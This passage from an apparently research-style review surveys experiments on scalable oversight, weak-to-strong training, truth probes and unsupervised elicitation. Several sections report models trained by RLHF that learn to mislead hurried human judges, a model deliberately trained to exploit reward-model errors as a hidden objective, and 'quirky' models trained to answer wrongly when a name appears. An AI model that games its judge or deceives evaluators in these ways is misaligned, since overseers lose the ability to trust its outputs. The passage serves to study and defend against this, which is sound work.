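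| 0.2 | 77% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.49 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.59 |

A developer who looked only at the reward would see steady improvement.

The danger grows when the model has more answers to choose from. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers. The overseer gives the true one a score of 0.9 and 998 false ones a score of 0.1, but mistakenly gives the last false answer 0.95. A model that copied the overseer's scores on a random sample of answers would probably never see this mistake, but a model trained by reward will come to prefer that false answer once it has tried it often enough. A model trained by reward also learns to avoid true answers that the overseer wrongly rejects.

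A model can learn to win a judge's approval without predicting the judge. Through selection by reward, it may happen to write something convincing, score well and then write more of the same. A model that predicts the judge uses what it knows about the judge to choose its answers, even in situations where it has never earned a reward. An experimenter can tell the two apart by giving the model new information about the judge and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

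### Modelling what the judge believed

Developers could also use predictions of the judge's beliefs to correct the judge's feedback. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating that reward as feedback on the grasp people thought they saw.

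Their theory describes behaviour by its features, such as "the hand holds the ball". Let λ(i) be how strongly feature i is really present, ε(i) how strongly the person believes it is present, and R(i) how much the person values it. Then

value of the behaviour = Σ λ(i) R(i)

feedback from the person = Σ ε(i) R(i)

Ordinary training treats a person's feedback as if it were the value of what really happened. If developers know what the person believed had happened, they can infer the reward function R from the feedback and use it to calculate the actual value.

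Suppose a person scores videos based on two features, "ball grasped" and "hand near the ball". In the first video, the hand only hovers near the ball, but the person believes that both features are present and gives it 10. The two features together are therefore worth 10, so a real grasp deserves 10, but we can't yet tell what hovering is worth. In the second video, the hand is clearly near the ball without holding it, and the person gives it 2. Being near the ball is worth 2 and grasping it adds 8, so the first video should have scored 2.

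Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about all the available observations cover, in a linear sense, the combinations of features that can really occur. If the person never saw a video that separated hovering from grasping, even perfect knowledge of their beliefs might not be enough to determine what hovering is worth.

In practice, nobody has an exact list of a person's features and beliefs. The paper proves that a rougher model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact one allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. It suggests building such a model from the internal features of a large AI system but reports no experiments. The theory also assumes that developers can tell which features a behaviour actually has, which in the SmartVault would mean already knowing whether the diamond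 is there.

### When the judges are people in a hurry

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how rewarding a model affects human judgement of its output. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model usually scores the model's output. One model chose between two answers to each question about a long story and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. For the story questions, one reward model had learnt from human verdicts on this task and another from people's general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming model earned a reward if its code passed the two simplest tests.

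People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
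| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were correct. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less and contained more believable invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers fooled people far less often.

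Wen and colleagues suggest that the programming model may have learnt to predict the judges' tests. Selection would also explain the result, because training rewarded programs that passed simple tests and the judges wrote simple tests too.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review of the code published in ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems with the training. The software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. The reviewers used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still learn to argue well. When the reviewers repeated the training with the general reward model,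 the trained models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

The reviewers then ran a corrected version in which they gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they removed the story text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learnt so little, but another part of the original set-up must have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

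The reviewers repeated only one of the three experiments and used no new human judges. They found that the software for the programming task had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't test how much this mattered. The original researchers told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real judges often can't check everything.

The review doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But in the question-answering experiments, the judge couldn't check the answer and the model usually couldn't determine it, so we can learn little from them about ordinary training. They also don't show what a model would do if it could determine the correct answer but would be rewarded more for giving a different one.

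### When the judge has the right answer

Reward can go wrong even when the judge sees the correct answer. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to predict the next line of everyday conversations. In one approach, a judge built from the same base model compared each attempt with the line a person had really written. It gave up to one point for similar meaning and one for including all the same information. In the other approach, the model learnt directly from the real lines. The researchers tried both with and without letting the model reason first:

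| Training | Average log-probability of the real line | How often people preferred the model's line to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real lines | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real lines, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The model learnt to write long, overeager replies full of unnecessary detail. The judge scored these replies highly, but they sounded nothing like the people in the conversations.

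The human preferences show that the model's replies had become worse. The lower log-probability alone doesn't establish this, because the model could have just settled on one style of reply. The comparison used two human judges and 100 conversations, so the difference between 47.25% and 49.75% means little, but losing every comparison is unlikely to be due to chance. Reasoning improved the results when the target was the real line and made them worse when the target was the judge's score. These results show only selection by reward, since Gandhi and colleagues didn't test whether the model represented what its judge liked.

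A more realistic judge might help. Yang and colleagues also trained a chess tutor, rewarding it when a simulated student found a better move after reading its advice. When GPT-5.4 played the student, the share of the tutor's advice without misleading errors fell from 75.7% to 71.6%. That would make sense if GPT-5.4 often succeeded whatever the tutor said, as the models playing pupils did in arithmetic. When the student was a model trained on real players, the share rose to 90.5%. However, this second reward also penalised advice that misdescribed the board, so the more realistic student may not explain all of the improvement.

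### A model trained to please its judge

The clearest evidence of prediction comes from a model that researchers at Anthropic trained for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.). They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles and memos that described these errors as real, then used examples and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of them. Exploiting the other five didn't affect the reward, and the researchers removed examples in which those five could have come up.

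After this training, the model exploited the five held-out errors much more often as well. Selection can't explain that on its own, because the model had never earned a reward for them. Two comparisons help to identify the cause:

| Training | Exploitation of the held-out errors |
|---|---|
| Documents about the 52 errors only | About the same as the original model |
| Examples and rewards for the 47 errors only | Much less than with both kinds of training |
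| Both | Much more than the original model |

The documents gave the model information about its judge, and the rewards taught it to act on that information.

After training, Marks and colleagues also showed the model several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, and asked a question about a different article. The model sometimes put a pointless code block in its answer. It exploited new preferences like this more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to other groups, such as mathematicians. A model that only repeated rewarded habits would not be expected to make that distinction.

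The researchers supplied both the false information and the rewards for using it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to please its judge in general, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Predicting that a judge likes chocolate in recipes is also much easier than predicting which false statements a person will believe.

The training method seems to matter. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used pairs of replies, training the model to make the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely. This model also exploited the held-out errors, but a model trained only to copy high-scoring replies did not exploit them in the same way. Perhaps a model learns a set of habits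 from good replies alone, but also learns what the judge is scoring when it can compare them with bad ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature that became active both when the model exploited several different errors and when it processed the documents describing them. This is consistent with the model having connected its separate habits to what it had learned about reward models, but the evidence is only suggestive because the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text.

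## Training methods and tests that separate truth from the overseer's view

ARC used thought experiments to evaluate its penalties on the reporter, but researchers have tested other methods on real models. The best known of these adds a term to the loss that rewards a student model for confidence in its own answers.

### Rewarding the student's own confidence

Burns and colleagues call this term the auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question, the student minimises

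loss = (1 − α) × CE(supervisor's label, student) + α × CE(student's own answer, student)

CE is the cross-entropy, and the student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to "yes" or "no". The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student can therefore learn what the task is from the supervisor's labels before its own answers begin to count.

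Minimising both terms is the same as training on one blended label. Suppose the correct answer is "no" and α is 0.75:

| Supervisor's probability for "yes" | Student's own answer | Blended label for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (wrong) | "No" (right) | 0.20 |
| 0.2 (right) | "Yes" (wrong) | 0.80 |
| 0.8 (wrong) | "Yes" (wrong) | 0.95 |

If only the supervisor is wrong, the student keeps its correct answer, but the student also keeps its own mistakes when the supervisor is right. If both are wrong, the student learns to be more confident in the mistake than the supervisor was. Once α reaches 0.5, the blended label never favours the supervisor's answer over the student's, so the method works only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

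On the language tasks, this method raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few cases they agreed with the truth more often than with the labels they had trained on. With large gaps in ability, stopping training at the ideal moment added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with 15 under plain training, so there was less overfitting left to prevent.

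Smaller students did slightly worse with the extra term than without it. EleutherAI's 8-billion-parameter student did better with it on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports that the term lowered PGR from 4% to −11% when GPT-2 supervised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. A negative PGR means that the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. With a better supervisor, the same term raised PGR on BoolQ from 18% to 33%.

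Burns and colleagues set the rounding cut-off so that exactly half of each batch comes out as "yes", which suits their balanced datasets. Simpler confidence terms did badly on imbalanced data or without this balancing. If only one vault scene in a thousand shows a theft, developers need another way to set the cut-off. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the share of "yes" answers from the supervisor's labels, but an overseer who misses most thefts would make that cut-off wrong too.

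In the earlier experiment, the confidence loss barely helped when the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict. A likely reason is that the student learnt to repeat the verdict early in training, when only the labels counted towards the loss. The student's own answer was then the same as the supervisor's, so the confidence loss reinforced it.

Burns and colleagues also tried more direct ways to discourage copying, including stronger weight decay, dropout and random noise added to the labels. The noise made students worse at simulating the supervisor early in training. None of these changes improved the final result, though the team didn't tune each method fully.

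### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

If a student learns little from a much weaker supervisor, developers can put other models in between. The weakest model labels data for a slightly stronger one, which labels new data for the next, and so on up to the strongest.

Suppose a supervisor solves 40% of some puzzles, and three larger models could reach 50%, 60% and 70% with true labels. If the supervisor trains the largest model directly and this recovers a tenth of the gap, that model reaches 43%. If the supervisor instead trains the smallest of the three, each model trains the next, and each step recovers half of its gap, the models reach 45%, 52.5% and about 61%.

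Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess, using two intermediate models and a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. Under plain training, accuracy levelled off as students grew. With bootstrapping it kept rising, and the largest students gained most. In early experiments, they saw only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. Chess was the setting where performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the gap in ability widened, so there was more to gain there from smaller gaps.

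Bootstrapping has no step that checks a label against the truth. If the first supervisor has a misconception that each later model can easily learn, the misconception can reach the final model.

### Training on what the overseer can judge

Developers can avoid many of the overseer's mistakes by training only on questions that the overseer judges reliably, as ARC proposed for the SmartVault's reporter. The model then has to apply what it learnt to harder questions, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation.

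Chess puzzles suit this test because each has a difficulty rating based on how often people solve it. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles, with rating cut-offs between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on puzzles much harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, however, they did about as well as before this training, or slightly worse.

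For the language tasks, the team defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. With only true labels and a fixed number of training examples, accuracy generally rose when the team allowed harder examples into the training set. This suggests that easy examples leave out something useful even when correctly labeled, although large models often did well with easy examples alone.

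Even correct labels on easy questions can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. To tell them apart, developers would need answers to hard questions, which the overseer can't supply.

### Choosing which labels to trust

Developers can collect labels on every question and discard the doubtful ones, instead of choosing easy questions in advance. The simplest filter keeps the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5% to 20% and found that this helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

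A supervisor's internal activity may be a better guide than its stated confidence. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, built a filter from it:

1. Give the weak supervisor questions with known answers, and mark each of its responses right or wrong.
2. Train a small network to predict those marks from the supervisor's activations at the last token of its response.
3. Have the supervisor answer new questions, and use the network to score each response.
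4. Train the student on the responses with the highest scores.

For general knowledge, the network learnt from one multiple-choice benchmark and then scored answers to five others. The accuracies were:

| Supervisor and student | Task | Unfiltered labels | Most trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 and 13 billion parameters | General knowledge | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 and 14 billion | General knowledge | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
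| Qwen3, 1.7 and 4 billion | Competition mathematics | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| OLMo2, 1 and 13 billion | Chess | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 and 14 billion | Chess | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Filtered labels unexpectedly beat true ones in the last row. The filter tends to pick easier puzzles, but unfiltered labels of the same difficulty did not help the 14-billion-parameter student. The dataset counts 5% of the selected moves as wrong, but the chess program Stockfish often rated these moves higher than the official answers. Replacing them with the official answers lowered accuracy slightly, to 43.6%. That student still did better than one trained on an ordinary set of true labels, so most of the benefit came from which puzzles the filter selected.

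Filtering also improved bootstrapping. A chain of Qwen3 models trained on filtered chess labels ended at 48.2%, compared with 39.1% without filtering.

To decide how many labels to keep, developers can check a small sample of them. If n checked labels score above some cut-off and a share r of these are wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 500 checked labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 5.5 percentage points. In one test, Uzunoğlu and colleagues aimed for at most 10% wrong labels and could keep 16.1% of the pool. But a limit on the average error rate still allows all the remaining errors to share one pattern, such as a reflection in the lens.

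A more basic limit for human oversight is that this filter uses the supervisor's activations, which developers do not have for a person. The paper leaves noisy human labels to future work. In its tests, the filter also worked less well when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

The BoolQ experiments by Lang and colleagues were part of a test of a different filter, which asks what the student knows. They trained a classifier to predict whether the student could answer a question correctly, using questions from another dataset with known answers. If the classifier gives a probability above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as supervisor, PGR was:

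| Dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 35% |

Unlike the confidence loss, this method relies on the student only where there is some reason to trust it. It is less clear whether the classifier measures knowledge. In the paper's six published examples, the three high-scoring questions include a correct proposed answer, while the three low-scoring ones include one that is close but wrong, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. The score may therefore partly reflect whether the proposed answer is right.

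Agreement among judges is another possible sign of a good label. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses several automatic judges to check each step of a model's reasoning about biology. It scores each step by how much the judges agree on that step and how much they agree on the 20 most similar steps, then uses both scores to choose training data. The paper reports competitive results with fewer labels. However, if every judge makes the same mistake on a whole group of similar steps, both scores will be perfect even though the labels are wrong.

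EleutherAI tried to find the supervisor's wrong labels without using any true answers. It trained probes on the student's activations to predict the supervisor's labels, then either dropped the 10% of labels that differed most from the probe's predictions or replaced the labels with those predictions. Both methods usually did worse than plain training. EleutherAI concluded that developers need a validation set with more reliable answers than ordinary human supervision provides, because a method that works on one task may fail on another.

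### A few careful labels or many cheap ones

Reliable answers cost more, so developers have to choose between quantity and quality. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, gave a cheap label a price of $0.10 and a careful one a price of $1. The cheap labels came from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the careful ones were the true answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student trained first on the cheap labels and then on the careful ones. Averaged over three datasets, the best results for each budget were:

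| Budget | Best share of labels that are cheap | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A very small budget buys too few careful labels for the student to learn the task, so many cheap, rough labels work better. Once the student has learnt most of what it can from cheap labels, one careful label helps more than another ten cheap ones. At $257, the best split is roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 careful ones. With a large enough budget, it is best to buy only careful labels.

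Mallen and Belrose also found ways to raise accuracy without increasing the budget. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%. At $257, using the careful labels on the questions where the student was least confident raised it from 77% to 79%. The second method might miss the errors that matter here, though, because a student that has learnt to reproduce its supervisor's errors may be confident in those wrong answers.

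Larger models seem to need fewer careful labels. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, 1,024 careful labels did not reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with only ten examples, although OpenAI's earlier training may have made this easier.

In oversight, this favours having an expert spend a day on a hundred difficult judgements rather than ten thousand quick ones. It also fits the earlier results in which extra labels taught students their supervisor's errors. But it assumes that careful labels are true. Residual-as-Teacher also needs some true labels, which are unavailable at any budget for questions that nobody can check.

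### Models that lie for Bob

A developer who lacks the correct answers to hard questions can't score the model's replies, but may still be able to read the truth from its activations. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), using models that could answer correctly but had been trained to say something else.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of 12 tasks and 8 base models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. He thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and that a review is positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

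They then trained linear probes on the model's activations for the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This tested whether the probes still worked when the questions were harder and the model was about to give a wrong answer.

The team measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

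| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's labels, tested on Bob's hard questions | 0.53 |
| Best method trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard questions | 0.79 |
| Trained on Alice's true labels, tested on Alice's hard questions | 0.87 |

The best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%. Results ranged from 92% on film and product reviews to about 40% on science questions.

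Alice always gives the right answer, so a probe trained on her examples could learn to track either the truth or whatever the model is about to say. The same ambiguity arises in training the SmartVault reporter. Here, what a probe tracked depended mostly on its layer. Probes on the middle layers kept tracking the truth when Bob appeared, while probes on some later layers switched to tracking the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe performed nearly as well as the best probe on Alice's examples, a rule that needs no information about Bob.

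They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It recovered 54% of the gap when it learnt from Alice's easy questions. Because CCS needs no labels, it could in principle learn directly from the hard cases, but when the team gave it all the examples, including Bob's, it recovered only 15%.

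Another approach tried to detect a change in the model's behavior without working out the right answer. The team recorded how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new example departed from that pattern. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of about 0.95. The method depends on the model behaving differently for the two names, so a reporter that had always simulated people, on easy and hard questions alike, might show no such change.

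The experiment also made the truth easier to find than it might be in practice. Each model trained on correct answers for Alice and wrong ones for Bob, so training rewarded it for keeping track of the truth. Training only on flawed labels would not reward this. Burns and colleagues came closer to that case with student models trained on weak labels. The students' activations still revealed the truth, but their training was brief. Neither experiment shows what would remain after prolonged training on a human overseer's mistakes.

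### How far truth probes carry over

Later work has looked more closely at whether a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision, and presents them as a promising way to draw out a model's knowledge.

A probe can score well on one set of statements without having learnt to detect truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, and those from the fourth layer on separated true from false almost perfectly. But on negated versions of the same statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 got nearly every label backwards. Probes from the middle layers handled both versions, so accuracy on the original statements did not show which probes would also work on the negated ones.

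*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares earlier truth probes with a classifier that sees only the wording of the statements. Both learn from one dataset and then face another:

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13-billion-parameter model | Probe, 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
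| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The translation result is hard to explain by surface wording. In the second test, changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses which number pairs make a true statement, and the smaller model's probe was nearly always wrong. Training on both kinds of comparison presumably led the probe to learn something more general.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily destroy such a direction. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth probe to Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. The probe's median AUROC on new true and false statements was 0.96. It would be weaker as an alarm than that figure suggests, because at a threshold where it accepted 1% of false statements as true, it typically recognised only half of the true ones.

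The probe's scores also reflected what the fine-tuning had taught. Negating a claim from a model's own training documents lowered the claim's score, while negating a rival claim raised it. This would be expected if the model had come to treat its training documents as true. If an overseer's labels changed a model's beliefs in the same way, a probe's scores might reflect the changed beliefs.

Most of these tests use facts about cities, numbers and translations. A well-informed person would answer such questions correctly, so a probe that detects what that person would say would score as well as one that detects the truth. To tell the two apart, researchers need questions on which informed people are wrong and the model is right.

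### Letting the model label its own data

Unsupervised elicitation removes the overseer's labels altogether. In internal coherence maximisation, from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a model searches for labels that fit together. Each set of labels gets the score

U = α × P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, as a sum of log-probabilities. The term I counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Without I, the model could get a good score by labelling everything "true".

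The search starts from about eight randomly labeled examples. It picks another example, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. To avoid getting stuck early, it also sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on. Developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

This method matched training on true labels for checking arithmetic solutions and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because the popular answers to those questions are often false. In another test, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time. The model was right 80% of the time, the same as when it was trained on true labels, so it can't have reached that accuracy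 by predicting what those annotators would say.

The method finds whichever idea makes the labels most coherent to the model, which may not be the one the developers want. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, accuracy was no better than chance, as they expected, because nothing in the data indicated that preference. A harder problem for oversight is that people's beliefs are also a coherent idea to a model trained on human writing, so the method could find what people believe instead of what is true.

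Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether methods for eliciting the truth from models would pick up other features of the text instead. They gave models pairs of solutions to arithmetic problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were factually correct, and nearly all the methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual accuracy.

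The methods also worked less well when failures were rare. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method trained on them separated safe from malicious commands with an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The methods' confidence was about as high for political opinions, which have no correct answer, as for arithmetic.

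Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes and, separately, combining unlabelled hard questions with labelled easy ones. Both approaches helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They tested prompts and probes but did not fine-tune any models, so the results don't rule out better versions of unsupervised elicitation. They mainly warn that developers would use it where they have no answers to check its results against, so a failure could go unnoticed.

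### Holding a false belief or predicting one

Probes and self-labelling look for what a model has learned. An experimenter can also change what the model has learned about someone's beliefs and check whether its own answers change to match. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a 2026 research note, applies this test to the beliefs of the model's persona, the assistant character called Qwen3.

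The researchers wrote about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false, and trained the model on them. One such claim was about the role of lipoic acid in an enzyme. They then asked the model eight questions about what Qwen3 believes and eight about the claim itself, under several system prompts. A model that predicts what its persona would say should repeat the false claim when the prompt calls it Qwen3, but not when the prompt calls it Claude. A model that answers as well as it can should give the true answer under both prompts, because the documents state it.

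Under every prompt, the model showed that it had learnt what Qwen3 supposedly believed. It also asserted most of the harmless false claims itself, moderately often when the prompt called it Qwen3 and less often otherwise. It asserted harmful claims, such as a false statement about when a toxic gas can form, much less often. When the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them, it reported Qwen3's supposed belief but didn't adopt it.

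They read this as mostly evidence against pure prediction, since a pure predictor would repeat an error whether or not it could harm the user. Even the partial effect has another explanation, which is that the prompt "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to play a part. The prompt that openly asked for role-play produced the most false answers. The results also varied between claims. The model repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space just as often when the prompt called it Claude.

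The false beliefs in this experiment belong to the assistant, not to an overseer, but the same design would work for overseers' beliefs. Researchers could train a model on documents that describe a new misconception among its overseers and also state the truth, then ask the model about the subject. Unlike a direct translator, a human simulator should start giving the overseers' wrong answer. The prompts would have to avoid naming the overseers, or the model might again be playing a part on request.
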